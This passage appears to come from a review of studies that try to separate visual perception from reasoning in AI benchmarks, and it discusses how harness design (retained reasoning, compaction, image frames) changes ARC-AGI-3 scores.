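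Pictures of text come much closer to equivalence, since the words are identical. But Tang and colleagues point out that such pairs mainly test whether a model can recognise symbols, and barely test whether it can reason from a diagram. A designer therefore has to choose between pairs that match almost perfectly and pairs in which the picture does something that text cannot. *TwinICL* compromises by using shapes simple enough to name in one word, but acknowledges that its results may not carry over to cluttered scenes.

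The same problems arise with speech. van Sprang and colleagues criticise Omni-R, a 2024 benchmark that presents exam questions as text, images, video and audio, for not checking whether models had read the text in the pictures correctly. A fair comparison of spoken and written reasoning problems would need a similar check, in which the model writes down what it heard. It would also need careful scripts, because "two times *a* plus *b*" read aloud can mean 2*a* + *b* or 2(*a* + *b*). The speaker can say "open bracket", but people don't normally talk that way, so a model that does well on the recording may still struggle with ordinary speech.

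## Experiments that separate perceiving a problem from solving it

When a model gets a visual puzzle wrong, it may have misread the picture or reasoned badly about it, and its total score can't show which. Let *p* be the share of items a model perceives correctly, *r* the share of those it solves, and *g* the share of misperceived items it gets right anyway. Then

score = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*g*.

Suppose *g*, the chance of answering a misperceived item correctly, is 5%. A model that perceives 60% of the items correctly and solves 90% of those scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%. A model that perceives 95% correctly and solves about 59% of those also scores 56%. If the misperceived items are no harder than the rest, perceiving every item correctly would raise the first model's score to 90% but the second's only to about 59%.

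### Checking what the model saw

In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) tried to measure these quantities on 209 multiple-choice puzzles made from pictures of real-world objects. In a typical puzzle, the model sees a frog's egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and has to choose what comes next. Each model had to describe the puzzle as if to a non-sighted reader and then solve it in the same reply. GPT-5.2 compared the descriptions with reference versions that people had checked, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 92.8% of the time.

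The researchers did not report *g*, but it follows from their other figures.

| Model | Correct descriptions (*p*) | Right after a correct description (*r*) | Right after a failed description (*g*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% (43 of 184) | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% (18 of 79) | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% (2 of 16) | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% (27 of 30) | 90.9% |
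| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% (28 of 32) | 88.0% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. The two small models scored about that after a failed description, as we would expect if they had misread the picture. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored as well after a failed description as after a correct one, so their failed descriptions are poor evidence of bad vision. They may have left out a detail that they still used to solve the puzzle, or the judge may have been too strict. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a failed description is not a reliable signal.

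Claude Opus 5 made 19 mistakes, 16 of them on puzzles it had described correctly, so most of these errors probably came from reasoning. The researchers also gave the reference descriptions to the three older models. On sequence puzzles, this raised LLaVA's accuracy by 41.7 points but GPT-4o's by only 3.3, which fits the difference in how well the two models had described the pictures on their own.

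### A two-stage test of ARC-style puzzles

People usually find ARC puzzles easier than models do, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that models reason poorly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the main problem was vision. They tested this by splitting the work into two stages:

1. A vision-language model receives one picture from the puzzle and describes its objects, colours and patterns. It doesn't see the other pictures, so it can't describe how an input changes into an output. The researchers repeat this for every picture.
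2. A model receives all the descriptions together with the original pictures, infers the rule and applies it to the test picture.

They compared the results with the usual one-stage method, in which the model gets only the pictures. They used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids. Bongard-LOGO contains drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, and the task is to decide which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE contains examples of which objects make a board light up, and the task is to decide whether new combinations will light it, won't light it or leave the answer uncertain.

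| Puzzles | Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker model alone | With its own descriptions | With the stronger model's descriptions | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | o1 | 8.1% | 20.1% | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.1% | 20.1% | 32.9% | 34.2% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | o1 | 62.0% | 73.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 22.0% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |

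A model's own descriptions of the pictures raised its score by 11 to 12.5 points. On Bongard-LOGO and ACRE, the descriptions alone, without the pictures, gave most of this gain. The ACRE gain is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among three answers would score about 33% if each question counts separately.

Descriptions from a stronger model helped more. In three of the four comparisons, they closed at least 85% of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model, which suggests that most of the gap came from vision. The exception was o1 on Mini-ARC, where they closed only 53%. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that o1 may have seen Mini-ARC in training, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ARC-AGI. But o1 may also reason better than GPT-4o on these puzzles, which is the kind of difference this comparison should reveal.

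The researchers then read the models' written reasoning on 200 puzzles and attributed each error to the first step that went wrong. The four steps were perceiving the examples, inferring the rule, perceiving the test picture and applying the rule. The table groups the two perception steps together and the two reasoning steps together.

| Puzzles | Perception errors, one stage | Reasoning errors, one stage | Perception errors, two stages | Reasoning errors, two stages |
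|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (50) | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100) | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE (50) | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |
| Total | 103 | 17 | 62 | 34 |

In the one-stage test, 86% of the errors began with perception. Better vision might not have fixed all of these, because the method counts only the first mistake, and a model that misread a puzzle might also have failed to find the rule. With descriptions, perception errors fell by 41 but reasoning errors rose by 17, so the total fell by only 24. The classification is also partly subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it perceived.

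Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that ARC-style tests mix perception with reasoning and may make models seem worse at reasoning than they are. Their results support this for the models they tested, but GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were old by 2026, and the experiment did not include the full-size ARC-AGI puzzles. The published instructions for describing Mini-ARC and the sample description both refer to colours by number. The describer may therefore have worked from a grid of digits, in which case the Mini-ARC gains would be weaker evidence about vision.

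### Replacing the picture with a caption

A simpler experiment replaces the picture with a caption. If the score stays the same, the caption contains enough of the information the questions require. In an early example from 2024, reported in *BLINK*, Fu, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4V write detailed captions without tailoring them to the question, then gave the captions to a text-only version of GPT-4.

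On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the text-only model scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V, which saw the pictures. On MMMU, the college-level test, it scored 47.2%, 9.6 points below GPT-4V. On the researchers' own benchmark, BLINK, the text-only model did no better than chance. BLINK has 14 kinds of task that most people can do at a glance, such as saying which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People scored 95.7% and GPT-4V scored 51.3%, while guessing would score 38.1%.

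Fu, Hu and colleagues chose tasks that they thought would be hard to put into words, and the result is consistent with that. But GPT-4V wrote the captions, and it could barely do the tasks itself, so the captions may have failed because it perceived the images poorly. A better observer could write "the left point is closer", but that caption would already contain the answer. When a question asks only for a perceptual judgement, there is no separate reasoning stage to test.

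Two years later, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight open-weight models on nine benchmarks under five conditions: the original picture, a caption, no picture, a blank white picture and random noise. One model, InternVL3-14B, wrote all the captions. In about a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the picture. They mostly averaged the last three conditions, so their results don't show whether a blank picture affects models differently from no picture.

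They measure how replaceable a picture is with

caption substitution = (score with picture − score with caption) / score with picture.

A value of zero means the caption works as well as the picture, and a negative value means it works better. On MMMU, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B had a value of −26.2%. It scored 45.3% with the pictures, which implies about 57% with captions. With neither, it scored about 48%. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 58.0% with the pictures, about 55% with captions and about 46% with neither.

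The researchers suggest that the InternVL3.5 models answer MMMU questions using knowledge from training, and that the pictures interfere. That knowledge could explain the 48%, but not the nine points that the captions added. The captions must have contained information that the model could use in words but had failed to get from the pictures.

Captions can also introduce mistakes. In one picture, a small cyan cube partly hid a small yellow one, and the caption described the yellow object as "cylindrical or rounded". A model that had correctly answered "cube" from the picture answered "cylinder" from the caption, though its reasoning was sound both times.

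### Diagrams in physics and geometry

Captions written by people should avoid most such mistakes. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) compares human captions with the models' own on problems with diagrams. The table gives average scores for five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Benchmark | Question only | Diagram | Model's own caption | Human caption |
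|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 13.1% | 46.9% | 42.1% | 73.2% |
| PhysReason | 28.6% | 28.7% | 34.0% | 39.0% |
| SeePhys | 22.9% | 26.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| PhysUniBench | 33.9% | 35.4% | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| OlympiadBench (geometry) | 28.9% | 32.1% | 33.9% | 32.4% |

Human captions raised scores by 26 points on Geometry3K, a set of school problems, but barely raised them on the olympiad problems. The Geometry3K result fits Jaiswal and colleagues' claim that perception is the primary bottleneck. On the other four benchmarks, however, the models still got more than 60% of the problems wrong with a human caption, so most of the failures there had another cause.

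The researchers also calculated a *recovery rate*, the share of problems a model failed with the diagram but solved with the human caption. In physics, it ranged from 7% for Llama 4 Maverick to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The low rates are hard to interpret because a model may succeed on a second attempt by luck. On PhysReason, when given the diagram, each model also failed about a quarter of the problems it had solved without the diagram. The researchers believe the models misread the diagram, but ordinary variation between two attempts could also have caused these failures.

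### Failing to see or failing to combine

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, concluded the opposite, that models mainly have difficulty combining information rather than perceiving it. They gave four small open-weight models simple logic problems. For example, given the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", a model should conclude that Bob is purple. The rules were always in text, but the facts could appear as text, synthetic speech or a simple diagram. Each condition had 1,000 four-option questions.

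| Facts the model received | All in diagrams | All in speech | All in text | Spread across the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One useful fact among irrelevant ones | 65.3% | 74.7% | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Three facts, all needed | 73.2% | 82.4% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

Spreading three facts across the formats gave an average score 21 points below that of the worst single format. If the models had merely been worse at reading diagrams, the score should have fallen between those of the best and worst single formats. Three of the models dropped sharply, but the fourth, Phi-4 Multimodal, did almost as well as it had with diagrams alone (79.1% against 80.0%).

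In a follow-up, the other three models named the facts almost perfectly when asked only to do that. They also did much better on the reasoning problems when they first listed the facts and then reasoned from the list. Wang, Hou and colleagues conclude that the models could recognize facts and reason from them, but had trouble doing both in one step.

The tasks differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. The logic problems used diagrams designed to be easy to read, so *p* in the formula was close to 100% and few errors could come from perception. The problems also stated the rules. In an ARC-style puzzle, the model has to pick out the objects and discover the rule, so it can misperceive much more. Neither study shows what the main bottleneck is for models in general.

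The studies also all found that models score higher when asked to write down what they see before reasoning. GPT-4o did better on Bongard-LOGO with its own descriptions, so it must already have been able to extract the useful information, at least when it looked at one picture at a time and was told what to describe. Its gain is as consistent with difficulty in combining steps as with difficulty in perception.

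Using stronger models to write the descriptions gives better evidence about perception, because both versions of the test have two stages and only the describer changes. With stronger describers, GPT-4o's Mini-ARC score rose from 20.1% to about 32%, and LLaVA-1.5's ACRE score rose from 34.5% to 82.5%. Splitting the task can't explain these further gains, but they could come from something other than better vision if the stronger model did some of the reasoning in its descriptions.

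### What the describer gives away

One of the Mini-ARC puzzles shows how this can happen. Here is an example input, in which 0 is black, 1 is blue, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

```
0 0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0 0
0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 4 1
```

The green pattern occupies a 3 × 3 area at the upper left. In the output, it has turned 180 degrees within that area, and the small block at the lower right has disappeared. The position of the yellow cell in that block determines how far the pattern turns. A describer could put the example into words at three levels.

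| Level | Description | What it gives away | What the solver still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Green at row 2, columns 1 and 2, and row 3, column 3. Blue at row 4, columns 4 and 5, and row 5, column 5. Yellow at row 5, column 4. In the output, green at row 1, column 1, and row 2, columns 2 and 3. | Exact colours and positions, and that black is only background | Group the cells, notice the turn and connect it with the yellow cell |
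| Objects | A green pattern in a 3 × 3 area at the upper left, made of the left and middle cells of its middle row and the right cell of its bottom row. A 2 × 2 blue block at the lower right with a yellow lower-left corner. In the output, only a green pattern, made of the top-left cell and the middle and right cells of the middle row. | Which cells belong together, and where the 3 × 3 area is | Notice the turn and connect it with the yellow corner |
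| Relations | The green pattern turns 180 degrees within its 3 × 3 area, and the block disappears. The block's lower-left corner was yellow. | The change from input to output | Connect the angle with the corner by comparing examples |

All three versions are accurate, but a model that succeeds only with the list of relations has done much less of the puzzle than one that succeeds with the list of cells. The list of cells gives away the least, but it also adds work, because the solver has to rebuild shapes that a sighted person sees at once. Giving the same model all three versions would help show which step it can't do alone.

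The describer in the two-stage test saw one picture at a time, so it could not have written the list of relations, but it could still group cells into objects. In the sample description of this input that Wang, Huang and colleagues published, the blue and yellow cells are a single "connected component" and the green cells suggest "possible grouping or repetition". The researchers count recognizing objects as perception because people do it immediately. Someone who thinks an ARC puzzle should test whether a solver can discover the relevant objects would count this grouping as help with the reasoning. The sample also wrongly places two of the green cells in the top row instead of the second.

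The boundary between perceiving a problem and solving it is harder to draw in physics. The captions in *Lost in Perception* cover a diagram's "governing principles" as well as its objects and quantities. A student who learns from the caption that a problem is about conservation of energy no longer has to choose the principle, which may be the hardest step. Jaiswal and colleagues treat identifying the principle as perception and only the derivation as reasoning. Under a narrower definition of perception, part of the improvement from human captions would count as help with reasoning.

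*VRIQ* has stricter rules for its reference descriptions, which must cover every panel and answer option without naming the rule or favouring an answer. GPT-5.2 wrote the drafts, and a person checked each one and corrected it if necessary. The rules reduce how much the descriptions help a model solve the puzzles, but they also limit which puzzles the researchers can use. The researchers left out rotation and three-dimensional puzzles, which they could not describe without losing information or risking giving away the transformation. They also left out all the abstract puzzles, the kind most like Mensa's. Of the 395 real-object puzzles in the remaining categories, 209 qualified. Conclusions from those 209 may not apply to puzzles that are hard to describe in words.

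In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott's standard for the verbal Mensa puzzles was that a blind person could draw from them. This ensures that a description is complete, but the description can still give away the rule. For example, "Each arrow points 45 degrees further clockwise than the one before" lets a reader who knows where the first arrow points draw the whole row, but it also states the rule. Lott could see the whole grid while describing each box, so Lott could have unintentionally chosen words that brought out the pattern.

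A stricter version of Lott's test would have a different person describe each box without seeing the others. This could make the puzzles unfairly hard, because one person might write "star" and another "pointed shape" for identical figures, hiding a repetition that is obvious in the picture. A fixed list of terms would prevent that, but whoever wrote the list would have to decide which differences between shapes to name, and so would again be choosing some of the features for the solver.

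## ARC-AGI-3: the same games under different interfaces

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 as a successor to the static ARC puzzles. Unlike a static puzzle, which the solver receives once, a game produces a new picture after every move, so its interface also determines how much of the game's history the player can use. The best models scored 0.5% or less in the month of its release. By November one model had scored 100%, but it scored only about 70% when it ran in different software.

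### What people see and what models receive

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 games, each played on a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 possible colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do, what the shapes represent or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one of the games, ft09. Small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, and clicking a tile changes its colour. Players have to work out these rules by clicking and watching what happens. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

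The designers wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception, so the games are turn-based and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. But people see a coloured grid on a screen, while models in the official test receive each frame as text, with one value for the colour of each cell. A frame has 4,096 cells and takes up roughly 4,000 tokens, and a move that sets off an animation can return up to seven frames. Two cells that touch vertically are about 64 values apart in the text, so the problem that static ARC grids pose for models is larger here.

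ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people and AI received identical information. Both received the same cell colours and list of available moves, but people saw the colours as a picture and could remember their thinking from the previous move. OpenAI later found that its models could not remember theirs.

### A score that squares the difference

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each completed level,

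level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²),

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model took. An unfinished level scores zero. (The formula printed in the Foundation's paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.) If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model earns (10 / 100)², or 1%.

| Model's actions on a level that takes people 10 | Score without squaring | Score with squaring |
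|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 83% | 69% |
| 15 | 67% | 44% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 30 | 33% | 11% |
| 50 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

The Foundation squares the ratio to penalise models that try moves blindly, but squaring also magnifies any handicap from the interface. If a hard-to-read frame or a lost memory makes a model take twice as many actions, its score on that level falls to a quarter. The cap has the opposite effect on very efficient models. A model that needs only half as many actions as people can take up to twice as many as it needs before its score drops below 100%.

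Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, and a model can't score more than the weighted share of levels it completes. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

To save money, the official test stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model in the 100-action example would therefore have scored zero. The Foundation considers the effect of this limit negligible, since a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. But players must complete the levels in order, so a model that runs out of actions on level 2 also cannot attempt the later levels, which are worth more.

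### What a human score of 100% means

The Foundation recorded 486 members of the public trying 414 candidate games, and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two people completed it on their first attempt. People can therefore solve every included game, but most attempts at the 25 public games failed. ARC Prize's figures for those games add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

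The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed that level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. A model that scores 100% has matched a typical successful player, which is harder than matching a typical player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

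ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median player because a single lucky run could set the baseline for a level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% so that one poor level would matter less. These changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

### A harness that worked on one game

In March 2026, the Foundation tested four leading models on the 55 *semi-private* games, which it doesn't publish but uses to test models through companies' online services. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

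Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python code to search and transform its record of the game. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

The Foundation concluded that neither perception of the frames nor the text format was holding models back, since a model with the right strategy could win through that format. It also concluded that harnesses built for these games are a poor measure of general intelligence, because their success doesn't carry over to games their designers haven't seen.

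The tr87 result shows that the text contained enough information to win that game. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid without help, because a program can find the objects in a list of numbers for the model. The two games also aren't good evidence that the harness failed to generalise. Its designers had been given three other games to work with, so tr87 was new to them as well. bp35 is also hard for people, whereas half of the 12 people who tried tr87 completed it.

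The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did little better, and both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize analyzed 160 of their runs and attributed the failures to three recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI's staff read this analysis, examined a newer model's attempts and reached a different diagnosis.

### Two settings that tripled a score

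The newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official test and 13.3% on the easier public games. It spent a long time on each move and made little progress. OpenAI traced much of this to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

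The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold about 42 frames at most. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of the game vc33, so a model could lose the record of a level's start before reaching its end.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. *Compaction* summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

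The score exaggerates gains in efficiency because it squares efficiency. It rose from 13.3 to 38.3, a factor of about 2.9, or 1.7 squared. A model that completed the same levels with 41% fewer actions would have gained as much. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed new levels, so squaring explains only part of its gain. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

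The experiment also led to an unfair comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's new score of 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the 38.3% came from the public games, and the 30.2% apparently came from the harder semi-private ones. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games with the official harness, slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's new score.

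### Twelve scores for one model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes. In the *Standard* harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it answers.

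| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

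Across reasoning effort settings, Astra's scores spanned 45 points with the Standard harness and only 3 with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

All six adapter scores are close to 100%, so the games were too easy to reveal much about whether reasoning effort makes a difference once a model can keep its reasoning. The harness effect ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 81 at low effort. The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each harness, and they came from different settings.

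Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With its private reasoning switched off, a model may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, a little private reasoning could be worse than none, because the harness deletes useful thoughts that would otherwise have been in the reply.

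Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness at their best reported settings, Astra leads by 62.7% to 7.8%. Those 55 points are more than half of the reported 92-point difference, so Constantin's title overstates the harness's role. Sol also scored higher when it could keep its reasoning, but it reached only 38.3%, and on easier games. Astra's 99.9% required both a stronger model and a harness that let it remember.

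With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. To keep track of a game, it invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and the moves it planned. The Standard harness lets a model keep notes like these, which may help explain why Astra did so much better in it than earlier models.

The gap between harnesses remained in later models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures ARC Prize released on December 4.

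| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points under one harness and 2.5 under the other. Someone choosing between them could reasonably see a large difference or almost none, depending on which harness is more like the software they plan to use.

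### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common, minimal interface. The harness gives every model all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions. ARC Prize's paper adds that a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games, in which case the score partly measures the designers' intelligence.

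OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models the way people use them. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, and its products keep that reasoning too. A test that deletes it puts the model in a situation that it wasn't trained for and that users of those products don't encounter.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he distinguishes harnesses made for the benchmark, which are not allowed, from general settings available to every customer, which are. He acknowledged that comparisons could be less equal if each company used its own settings, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

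The two harnesses test somewhat different constructs. If the ability of interest includes knowing what to write down for later, the Standard harness tests it, whereas compaction does part of that work for the model. If the ability of interest is learning an unfamiliar game, having to reconstruct one's own thoughts after every move is an auxiliary demand. The human testers never faced that demand, because they could remember the game between moves and didn't have to start again from notes each time.

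Testing models through a common interface doesn't necessarily put them on equal terms, either. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older service that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. A disadvantage of the Provider Adapter is that ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves, so testers know that the model remembered something useful but not what.

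### The games as short strings

These harness comparisons all keep the frames in the same form. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3 mixes a test of rule discovery with a test of visual perception. Its own 70 games show the player a short string of characters, usually on one line. As in ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, they must find out that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Each game was completed by at least one person on their first attempt.

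To find out how much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from vision and spatial reasoning, researchers rewrote five of its public games as short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal (24 and 23). The same model had scored 0.40% in the ARC Prize Foundation's March test.

The rewriting changed much more than the format. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that the new games are not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on space in a way that a line of characters can't reproduce. A short string also takes up far less of a model's memory than 4,096 cells. And their harness kept the model's reasoning between moves, which the official one did not. For a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, retained reasoning and compaction tripled the score with no change to the frames.

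The results come from a single model and combine runs from two harnesses, one of which let the model use code. The March score also came from different games and measured efficiency as well as completion. A more informative experiment would run Gemini 3.1 Pro on the five original games in the same harness as the rewritten ones. If it still failed, the format or the spatial content would be a more likely cause than lost memory.

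Battleday and colleagues' other experiment isolates the difficulty better. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of the rules of each of their 70 games, which included how to win but no advice on strategy. It won 18 games without the rules and 69 with them. In the remaining game, it completed seven of the eight levels with the rules and two without.

The strings, the controls and the harness were the same in both conditions, so Gemini could evidently read these games and carry out a plan in them, but it usually couldn't discover the rules. The description may also have helped it see which characters mattered, but the benchmark treats finding that out as part of discovery. The total score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't allow a similar conclusion, because a failure could come from misreading the frame, forgetting an earlier move or never finding the rule. Giving models the rules of the original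 games would help separate the last cause from the other two.

More elaborate harnesses did not help on the hardest string games. Prime Agent, an agent that uses Opus 5 and had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did no better on these string games than Opus 5 in the basic harness. The basic harness already preserved reasoning, and most games were short enough for the model to see the whole history, so a better harness had less to fix.

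### Pictures in place of text

In October 2026, Han and colleagues gave models the ARC-AGI-3 games through VISTA, a harness that shows each frame as an image 512 pixels square. VISTA stores every frame, and the model can call up old ones, enlarge part of them or ask for the exact colour of chosen pixels. To find out which features mattered, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with a series of harnesses. Each row of the table adds one feature to the harness in the row above.

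| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33 |
| Images replace the text | 47.32 |
| More actions and time allowed | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two files for the model's notes | 70.05 |
| Stored frames that the model can retrieve and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel colours on request | 99.00 |

Han and colleagues take the rise from 13.33 to 47.32 as evidence that visual observations matter, but the two scores also came from different setups. The 13.33 came from the official test, which reached the model through OpenAI's programming interface, while the other six scores came from runs through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The researchers therefore treat the official score as an outside reference and compare only the other six directly. An otherwise identical Codex run with text grids would have shown how much of the 34-point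 rise came from the pictures.

Even if pictures caused most of the gain, better perception may not be the reason. An image takes about 308 tokens and a grid in the official text format roughly 4,000, so a seven-frame animation takes about 2,200 tokens as images and 28,000 as text. Han and colleagues suggest that pictures help partly by leaving more of the model's context free for reasoning.

Their comparison within the complete harness supports this. When they replaced the images with text grids and left the rest of VISTA unchanged, the score stayed about the same. With text, the model used slightly more actions and more than twice as many tokens (71.9 million per game, against 30.7 million with images). A harness that manages memory well can apparently make up for a format that takes more tokens.

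This comparison has limits too. With images, GPT-5.6 Sol used about half as many actions as the human baseline, so a moderate loss of efficiency with text might not have lowered its capped score. The two conditions may also have overlapped, because the model that received images could ask for exact colour values as numbers, and the one that received text may still have been able to enlarge stored frames as pictures. Several other systems have scored 99% or more on the public games using text grids and programs that the model writes to simulate the game, so a model with the right tools can score highly with text.

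In another experiment, Han and colleagues changed only the appearance of the frames, drawing the same games in three dimensions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 99.00 to 84.12, and the number of actions it took rose from 9,126 to 20,640. The rules and the harness were the same, so the more complicated pictures must have caused most of this loss. But the human baseline still came from people playing the flat version, and people might also need more moves if part of the board were harder to see.

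Part of VISTA's benefit comes from its tools for enlarging images, which help even when there is nothing to remember. On 39 still puzzles about mazes and tangled lines, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 41.0% with a single look to 63.2% with VISTA, while people scored about 92%. VISTA also gave the model more chances to think, which may explain some of the gain.

Some steps in the table are too small to interpret. The complete harness scored between 98.90 and 99.23 over three runs, but scores vary more in the middle of the scale. Lehmann and Vahdati ran a different harness ten times on the same 20 games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4 points. If the intermediate versions of VISTA vary as much, chance could explain the gains of about 4 points from longer time limits and from the note files, but not the 24-point gain from stored frames.

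All these games were public before the models that Han and colleagues tested were released, so the models may have seen them in training. This could have raised the scores in every row without causing the differences between rows. It also makes the 99.00, and the 100.00 that Claude Opus 5 reached with VISTA, weaker evidence of how well the models would play unfamiliar games.

### Models that build their own harness

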